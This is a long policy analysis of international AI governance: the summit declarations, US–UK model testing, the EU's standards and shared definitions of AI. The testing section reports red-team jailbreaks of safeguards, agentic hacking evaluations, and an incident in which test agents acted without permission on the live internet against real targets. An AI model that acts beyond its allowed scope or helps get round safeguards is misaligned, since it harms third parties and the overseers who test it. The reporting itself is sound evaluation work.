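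Even so, the Seoul commitments have probably changed more behaviour than any of the governments' declarations, because the safety framework is now part of both the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. But the weakness SaferAI found carries over to SB 53, which is easier for a company to comply with if its framework is vague.

### The wording that Washington rejected in Paris

France renamed the third event the AI Action Summit and broadened its subject. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people, while Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France’s AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract investors, and announced commitments worth €109 billion.

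The final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet", is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy and development. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Its practical results include a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. In a short passage on safety, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there, but make no new commitments on frontier AI.

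The United States declined to say why it did not sign, the Law Gazette reported. American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS. The text does mention gender equality, tie AI to the United Nations' development goals and reaffirm support for a UN dialogue on AI governance. Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and had already ordered the country out of the Paris climate agreement and ended federal diversity programmes.

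### Vance's case against heavy regulation

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He mainly argued that governments were about to regulate a technology before they had seen what it could do. He said too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He credited America's lead to its open regulatory environment, and predicted that the United States would receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028.

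Vance also argued that regulation protects the companies that are already ahead. When a large incumbent asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He said the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, made American firms police "so-called misinformation", and that the legal costs of the EU's GDPR led some smaller firms to block European users. The United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies, he said. He did call for international rules, but ones that foster AI rather than strangle it.

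His point about incumbents is fair for laws such as the GDPR, which applies to firms of every size and costs small ones proportionately more. It is weaker for rules on frontier models, because few start-ups would face the AI Act's systemic-risk duties or most of SB 53.

The United States' refusal to sign the Paris statement makes more sense as a rejection of its language and of a larger role for the UN than as a result of the complaints in Vance's speech. The statement imposes no rules on companies, and Vance mostly attacked EU laws that would have stayed the same whether or not he signed.

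*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution. Macron defended regulation at the same summit, saying that AI needs rules to advance. But the Europeans had already moved some way towards Vance's position. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who spoke after Vance had left, used much of her speech to promote a €200 billion investment drive. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* notes that the EU was also scaling back its plans for an AI Liability Directive.

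### Britain's different reason

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The United States, by contrast, reportedly wanted less international governance in the statement. A Downing Street spokesperson said the decision not to sign "isn't about the US", and Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

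Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the statement. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned that Britain could lose its credibility on AI safety by refusing to sign. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

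Ministers kept to their explanation, which Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated almost word for word that July in a letter answering a question from the House of Lords. The concern about security also fits the government's decision, days after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The explanation is harder to accept given what Britain signed a year later.

### What the US and UK accepted in New Delhi

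India held the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed its declaration. By 24 February, 91 countries and organisations had endorsed it, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published in full, covers seven subjects, including access to computing, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. It creates almost no commitments. Governments mostly "take note of" charters, platforms and guides that others have drawn up, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. On security, governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that allow innovation.

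The final AI Impact Summit declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". It also omits "human rights", "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were all in the Paris statement. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, is almost identical to the final text, so governments had settled nearly all of the wording before they met.

The United States therefore did not have to change its position to sign. The new declaration omits the language it had reportedly objected to in Paris, and refers twice to respecting national sovereignty or national laws. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used his speech in New Delhi to reject centralised oversight of AI. He urged other countries to build their own AI capabilities on American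 technology. The EU gave up more, since the declaration it endorsed lacks the references to human rights that it had supported in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris.

Britain's signature is the hardest to explain. The New Delhi text contains even less on global governance than the Paris one and does not mention national security, so by the standard ministers set in Paris, Britain should have refused again. Perhaps the government expected less of summit declarations by then. It may also have been unwilling to sign in Paris without the United States, though it denied this. The public record does not establish the reason, but the text of the Paris statement alone cannot explain both decisions.

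AI companies also made new voluntary promises in New Delhi. They agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Such testing could help a health ministry find out whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English. The new promises add nothing to the Seoul commitments on severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that participants had informally discussed child safety, national security and loss of control over AI, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

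### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' other lasting product is a scientific report. At Bletchley, governments supported a "State of the Science" review of frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, which had more than 100 contributors, came out shortly before the Paris summit. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February, before the New Delhi summit.

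The report reviews evidence on what general-purpose models can do, the risks they pose and how well safeguards work. It does not recommend policies. Governments that back it nominate experts to a panel that comments on drafts, but the scientists who write it decide its content. A government can therefore support the report without accepting every finding, and regulators with very different laws can use the same evidence.

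More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including the United Kingdom, China and the EU. The United States had backed the first edition but withheld its support from this one, which is largely about risk. In the same month, the Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which never mentions risk. Its decision not to back the report is a better sign of its position than its signature in New Delhi. Backing the report would not have committed the United States to anything, and most of the companies whose models the report examines are American.

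### Did the summits give up safety to gain members?

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), an analysis written before the Paris meeting, judged the first two summits successful but warned that their focus could drift as rival forums appeared. After Paris, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign. Investment was more prominent by then. In New Delhi, an Indian minister said he expected more than $200 billion of it within two years, and Nolan reports that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

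Others thought the earlier summits had focused on the wrong dangers. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the move away from existential threats but were disappointed by the lack of progress on governance. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. A government in East Africa may reasonably care more about whether its hospitals can afford AI, or whether a model works in local languages, than about computing thresholds in California. The number of endorsers rose from 29 at Bletchley to 60 in Paris and 91 in New Delhi, and China, which had not endorsed the Seoul texts, became an endorser again.

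The higher numbers support this view less than they appear to. Hosts decided whom to invite, and Britain had deliberately kept Bletchley small. Countries will also sign a declaration that requires nothing of them, whatever its subject. And none of the newcomers was among the governments that matter most for frontier AI, since the United States, China, Britain and the EU had all signed at the start.

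The hosts could have covered broader topics and kept the warning of catastrophic harm. The Bletchley Declaration contains that warning and also covers bias, privacy, jobs, the UN's development goals and help for poorer countries, all in a few pages. The Seoul ministers' statement has a section each on safety, innovation and inclusivity. Countries with other priorities, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia, signed both. Broader topics may have brought in more governments, but they do not explain why the warning was removed. The change of government in Washington and the hosts' wish for investment and a unanimous text explain that better.

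Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The New Delhi Declaration does not name a host for that summit or set tasks for it. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end, so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing forums. Geneva will be the first summit since the calls for controls on frontier AI in September and November 2026, and the Swiss could start with the thresholds that ministers in Seoul promised to work on.

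## Do the three governments test AI models together?

The American and British testing institutes have worked together since 2024, and that year they jointly examined two American models before the developers released them. The EU takes part only in an international network that mostly compares methods, and there is no public record of its AI Office testing a model before release.

Testing is easier to coordinate than law because two governments can run the same test and respond differently to the result. But they can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and in September 2026 the White House asked American developers not to let the British government test theirs.

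### What a testing institute does

Testers want to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm, and whether its safeguards would stop that person. UK AISI's "red team" tests the safeguards by imitating attackers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting, describes how an AI system at first refused to tell the team how to make a lethal mixture at home, but gave them a list of materials and a recipe after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. The team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

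To measure dangerous skills, testers often run the model as an agent. Their software gives the model a task, such as breaking into a practice server, and a list of tools. The model proposes a command, and the software runs it on a sealed-off virtual computer and returns the output. The cycle repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. In one American test from 2024, each model got ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The testers counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked, since a real attacker can also try again.

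A model's test score depends on the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, so two governments that want to compare results must first agree on methods. They must also agree on secrecy, because a description of how testers broke a safeguard would help other people break it, and an unreleased model is a trade secret. Unless a law requires access, the developer decides who gets it, and may trust one government but not another.

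### The 2024 memorandum and the first joint tests

The British and American governments agreed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, explore staff exchanges and test at least one publicly accessible model together. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A developer could therefore use its contract with one institute to limit what that institute shared with the other.

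The institutes soon did more than the memorandum called for. By the end of the year they had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both before release. The tests were "separate but complementary", according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and findings with the other, and the developer heard the results before release. These were the main scores, alongside the best score among the comparison models.

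| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

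The figure for o1's score on the British hacking challenges is in doubt. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives 36%, but the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%. The 36% may be a copying error, since Sonnet had scored 36% a month earlier.

The institutes needed common methods because a government that got only the headline score from its partner could easily misread it. Sonnet was slightly behind its best rival on the American hacking challenges and ahead on the British ones, but the American gap was a single challenge out of 40, well within the margin of error. Scores also changed between the two exercises. In the first, no model solved more than 36% of the British apprentice-level challenges, but in the second, one of the same models solved 46%. The testers had probably changed how they set up the agents or how many attempts they allowed.

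OpenAI's o1 showed its clearest new skill in cryptography, the mathematics used to protect data. It solved three cryptography puzzles that none of the comparison models could. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, helped the American institute with these early hacking tests.

In biology, Sonnet did worse than human experts on most of the American institute's questions, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software. The British institute withheld its biology findings on both models. That is understandable, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the two institutes reached the same conclusions about biological weapons, which ministers at the Seoul summit named as a severe risk.

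The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. The US institute got past them in most cases using publicly known methods, and the UK institute could also get past them routinely. Anthropic released the model anyway, and neither institute had the power to stop it. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. The findings on Sonnet became public four weeks after its release, and those on o1 about two weeks after its release.

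The institutes also had limited time, and they expected users to find better ways to exploit the models than testers could. The results may have understated what o1 could do, because the version they tested had trouble using software tools, and overstated how easily people could misuse it, because that version lacked some of the final safeguards.

### What survived the new names

In 2025 both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The change of government in Washington could have ended the partnership.

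CAISI and UK AISI continued to work together in 2025. In September NIST (2025) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed security problems after joint research by the two bodies. CyberScoop reported that the companies had given government researchers access to their models, training data and classifiers, which are filters that detect harmful requests. This access seems to have been deeper than in 2024. The work had also moved towards finding and closing security holes, which is easier to defend in an administration that dislikes regulation. According to OpenAI, for example, CAISI looked for ways to attack ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, in July 2025.

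The best evidence of a shared method is from July 2026, when the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published one set of results under both names, whereas in 2024 each had reported its own. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29.

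The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned about half of these into attacks that could take over a target. Kimi K3 managed none, although its safeguards did not stop it from trying. No one was defending the practice network, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

Kimi K3 was a politically easy case because it was already available to the public and no American company had secrets at stake. But for the comparison, the testers ran American models with some safeguards switched off, which shows how far American developers trusted the institutes.

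CAISI's independence has since come into question. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News. If British officials come to think that politics affects CAISI's findings, they will have less reason to rely on those findings.

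### Washington asks developers to keep Britain out

Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) that the White House's unpublished testing framework of August 2026 covers the hacking abilities of advanced American models. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asked whether the framework allowed developers to share models with other governments.

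In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI so that the United States could review them first, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

The companies did not object. Anthropic limited UK AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that draws on Politico and the Telegraph. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The earlier refusal suggests that the White House may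 not have been the only obstacle.

About two weeks later the administration reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI then tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November.

The dispute was short, but it showed that Britain's position is weak. The White House interrupted the tests without a law or even an order. The 2024 memorandum did not protect Britain, because it is an agreement between two institutes and cannot oblige a company to give either one access to its models. British access now depends on the goodwill of both the US government and the companies.

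The American position is understandable. A government might want to know first if a company on its territory has built a powerful hacking tool, and every extra tester is another place from which secrets could leak. A short American review before the British tests would meet that concern. The Straits Times, however, described the request as a ban on sharing until release, which would prevent UK AISI from warning anyone before the public could use the model.

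### A network that compares methods

The EU's main link to these institutes is the international network that leaders agreed at the Seoul summit to create. The network, which does not include China, began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network's first joint exercise, led by American, British and Singaporean experts, used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. The testers found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise tested models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the software that graded the answers both varied between languages. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for risks of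 fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information, but the participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in the models' scores.

These exercises can help regulators. A French or Kenyan authority, for instance, may learn little from an English-only safety test about how a chatbot treats its country's citizens. But the exercises did not give the EU the early access to new American models that Britain had.

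In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the release from the British technology ministry (DSIT) that announced the change, presented it as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American account was more political. According to NIST, CAISI linked the network's work to standards that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Both governments could accept measurement as a purpose, since governments can agree on how to measure a hacking skill without agreeing on what to do about it.

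In San Diego the members agreed on eight general points, which UK AISI set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, testers should state what a test is for, report their uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The members could not agree on what information to share, because publishing the details of a dangerous test may help someone reproduce the danger.

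They next discussed this question in Seoul in July 2026, at the network's latest publicly reported meeting. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as weapons data and ways to break safeguards, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute instead discussed how to choose tests when money and time are short. It advised testers to ask first which decision a test would inform and what result would change it.

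The network's first guidance document, published at the same time, covers automated tests of language models. It explains how to choose tests, keep settings comparable and get a model to perform at its best. If all the members follow it, they should have fewer of the problems that made the 2024 scores hard to compare. But the network took 20 months to produce it and has yet to publish guidance on agents, although the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were running as agents.

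### Britain's access and the EU's powers

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It has still found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The AI Office has legal powers, but the AI Act's exemption for research and testing makes its authority over unreleased models uncertain. It has also had less time than UK AISI to build expertise. In 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help assessing the risks of general-purpose models.

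| | UK AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The AI Act |
| Has tested models before release | Yes | Yes | None publicly known |
| Can fine a developer | No | No | The Commission can |
| Main weakness | Companies or Washington can end access | Depends on companies and on White House policy | Little known testing of its own |

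UK AISI has probably learned more than the EU's AI Office about what the strongest models can do, because its staff have used them before release. The AI Office mostly sees what developers report about their own models under the Code of Practice. But the AI Office may have learned more about what went wrong inside OpenAI and Anthropic during the 2026 break-ins, since it can require them to answer its questions. This comparison relies on what each body has made public, and the AI Office could have tested models without announcing it.

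Hands-on testing also has risks that reading documents does not. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten runs, an agent acted without permission on the live internet and targeted real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. UK AISI itself disclosed the incident.

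Britain's greater knowledge does not give it more control over developers. UK AISI has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). However, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has no AI law under which to order a developer to improve its methods. The EU's AI Office could demand corrective measures, but would need evidence to justify them.

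UK AISI could in principle pass its findings to the AI Office, but the developers' contracts might forbid this. The voluntary approach works partly because UK AISI cannot punish anyone, and companies would probably show British testers less if the results could lead to a European fine.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects data online. They did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. They had quickly reported the weaknesses to the US government and discussed with officials what to make public, according to *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the administration and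 the companies also coordinated their statements, after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

The US briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the European Commission, its AI Office or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the announcement. Some EU governments may have heard through their own intelligence services. EU law probably did not require the companies to report the discovery to Brussels. This is because the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers events that cause harm, and an unexploited mathematical weakness has not yet caused any.

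Telling few people at first made sense, since each one could have leaked the method. But European banks and hospitals rely on the same kinds of encryption as American ones, and their governments may need time to find and replace vulnerable systems. The companies could have warned EU officials that a problem existed without explaining how to exploit it. The delay may matter little if there really is no immediate threat, because organisations can already move to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The companies believe the weaknesses do not affect this newer encryption.

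Britain's early warning may also have had little to do with the agreement on AI testing. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which has shared intelligence with its American counterpart under a 1946 agreement. The EU has no comparable agency, so it may get the next such warning only if the US government or the companies choose to share it.

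## Are technical standards and reporting rules converging?

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have moved closer on how to define an AI system and on what its developer should report. They have not agreed on how a company should prove that it follows the rules. By late 2026, the EU, California and the Framework Convention used nearly the same definition of AI, but no American or British certificate could show that a product met the AI Act's requirements.

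### How a European standard gains legal force

The AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems but leaves the engineering details to harmonised standards. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, to write these standards. The request covers ten subjects, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

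Experts join JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, through their national bodies and draft the text there. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the standards. The national bodies consult the public on a draft and vote on it, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. Companies can then buy the standard, but it has no legal force until the Commission has checked it against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove by other means that its system meets those requirements.

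EN 18286, on the quality management system that a high-risk provider must have, is the first standard to get this far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital rules. The standard covers a company's procedures, so a provider could follow all of it and still have no recognised way to show that its hiring software is accurate or secure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything".

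Most of the other standards are unfinished. The table uses a July 2026 list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. It adds later or more detailed entries from *AI Risk Management* (2026), by the German standards body DIN, and from *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* in iTeh's standards catalogue.

| Subject | Latest public status found |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In effect since 14 October 2026 |
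| Risk management | Draft; German consultation closed on 11 November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Draft; publication listed for January 2027 |
| Logging | Draft; publication listed for May 2027 |
| Transparency, human oversight, datasets, bias | In development in July 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC were due to finish by April 2025, but the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU timeline. Committee members often could not agree on what a standard should cover, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a paper by the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

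To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the final vote if it did well in the consultation. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee would then address the comments in the next version. Companies may therefore have to work from a text with faults the committee already knows about.

The timetable is still tight. EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after adoption. If the logging standard comes out in May 2027 and takes as long, it will have legal effect only about three months before the high-risk duties start that December. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing European standards from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It also wants to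 clarify when it can use "common specifications", a fallback when standards are not ready.

Beyond the complaints about speed, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November to make the drafting more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Private committees are deciding much of what the Act's protections will mean in practice, so the public has a fair claim to know who takes part in them.

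Britain's national standards body, BSI, stayed in the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, so British experts help to write standards for an EU law that the UK Parliament has no say in. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced that BSI had also published EN 18286 as a British Standard, though no British law requires anyone to follow it. The United States is not a member of either organisation, but staff at the European offices of American companies can take part through a national standards body.

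### NIST's voluntary framework

The American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. Congress had ordered NIST to write it but made its use voluntary. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital buying software to prioritise emergency patients, for example, would decide who is responsible for it (govern) and work out who could be harmed and how (map). It would then test how often the software misjudges patients of different ages or ethnic groups (measure), and decide whether to fix it, restrict it or stop using it (manage). In 2024 NIST added a supplement on generative AI, which covers 12 risks, including help with weapons and confident false answers.

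The framework does not set a level of acceptable risk, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It has legal effect only where a law refers to it. In Texas, for example, a company that finds its own breach of the state's AI law through an internal review can use compliance with the supplement as part of its defence.

The framework is also easier for a president to change than a European standard is. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A European regulator that relied on the framework would depend on a text that the US government could rewrite for its own reasons.

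### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the AI Act

American, British and European experts write standards together in ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two bodies' joint AI committee had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full as a European standard, and the European Commission says European standards work relies on international standards where they fit the law.

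The best known of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI, and a company can pay an independent auditor to certify that it complies. But the standard's goals and definitions do not match the Act's, so the Commission requested a separate European standard, EN 18286.

Existing international standards and the Act differ mainly in whose risks they address. The standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals, according to the JRC paper. Suppose a bank's credit model wrongly rejects a few hundred disabled applicants. The bank might rate this as a small risk to itself because it loses little business and few people complain, but the Act is concerned with the harm to the applicants.

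ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society. But the certificate covers how the bank manages AI, not the credit model itself. The draft European standard on risk management is for providers of AI systems and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to DIN. But it leaves providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could follow it and accept different risks.

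Some international standards offer guidance but set no requirements, so following them cannot give a company the presumption that it complies with EU law. ISO and IEC are preparing a document of this kind on human oversight, so JTC 21 is writing its own standard on the subject. The JRC was more optimistic about transparency, where it thought a planned ISO/IEC list of the information to disclose could be a solid foundation. ISO and IEC published that list in 2025.

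A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse many of its records and procedures in the EU, but it still has to show that each high-risk system meets the Act. None of the European standards in the Commission's request covers the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, so developers of frontier models rely on the Code of Practice.

### What the Trade and Technology Council produced

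The United States and the European Union once had a forum for narrowing these differences, the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which they set up in 2021. In December 2022 its ministers published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. Officials planned to agree on terminology, cooperate in international standards bodies, develop shared ways of measuring AI systems and track new risks. The United Kingdom, which had already left the EU, was not a member.

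The list of terms came out in May 2023 with 65 entries, including "large language model" and "trustworthy AI", and a second edition followed in April 2024. It drew on existing American, European and international documents. Such a list helps officials avoid misunderstanding each other, but it had no legal force, and an American company could not use it to prove compliance with any rule. The roadmap's plan for shared measurement tools was more ambitious, but the council did not produce a set of tests that regulators on both sides accepted.

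The EU-US Trade and Technology Council had more influence through a side project, a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. American and European officials announced the code at the council's May 2023 meeting in Luleå, Sweden, and the G7 took up the idea that year. At the April 2024 meeting in Leuven, Belgium, they announced a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute.

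The ministers last met in Leuven. Nobody formally abolished the council, but the second Trump administration did not revive it. The roadmap depended on political support from both sides and had no treaty or permanent staff to keep it going.

### A shared definition of AI

The clearest success is the OECD's definition of an AI system. OECD members, including the United States and the United Kingdom, adopted it in 2019 with a set of AI principles, and Congress largely copied it into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, as EU lawmakers were finishing the AI Act. The Commission's proposed definition had listed specific programming techniques, but lawmakers replaced it with wording close to the OECD's, which the Framework Convention also uses.

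| | OECD, 2023 | AI Act | Framework Convention | US National AI Initiative Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | "Human-defined" |
| How the system works | Infers from input how to produce outputs | Same | Same | Perceives an environment, builds models from it and infers options |
| Examples of outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same | Same | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
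| Autonomy | Varies between systems | Part of the definition | Varies between systems | Not mentioned |
| Adapting after release | Varies between systems | Possible but not required | Varies between systems | Not mentioned |

The American wording is older and does not mention content. A court would probably still count a chatbot as AI, since a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The phrase "human-defined objectives" is a bigger problem, because a model may pick up aims in training that no one wrote down. The newer definitions cover such aims with the word "implicit".

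The AI Act's definition of an AI system differs from the OECD's in where it places the phrase about autonomy. The OECD and the treaty note in a separate sentence that systems vary in autonomy. The AI Act makes some autonomy part of the test, so it does not cover a tool with no independence from its user. Commission guidance from February 2025 also excludes some simple statistical forecasting. A government applying the treaty could decide to include such tools.

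American states have moved closer to the new version than Congress has. California adopted a definition in 2024 that includes implicit objectives and inference, and SB 53 uses similar wording. Britain has no general definition of AI in statute, but its 2023 white paper described AI by its adaptivity and autonomy.

The governments agreed on a definition more easily than on rules because a definition required them to give up little. For example, software that ranks job applicants would count as AI under every text in the table, but only the AI Act will place detailed duties on the company that sells it.

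### The G7 code and its questionnaire

The G7 includes the United States, Britain and three EU countries, and the EU also takes part. The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency, and that October its leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Its 11 recommended actions include testing models before and after release, publishing what they can and cannot do, protecting them from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

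At first there was no regular way to check whether anyone was following the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a public questionnaire in seven parts. Companies describe how they identify risks, how they manage them and secure their systems, what they disclose about their models, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The remaining parts cover labels for AI content, safety research, and work on wider goals such as health or education. For example, a company might have to explain whether outsiders try to break its safeguards and what it does with their findings.

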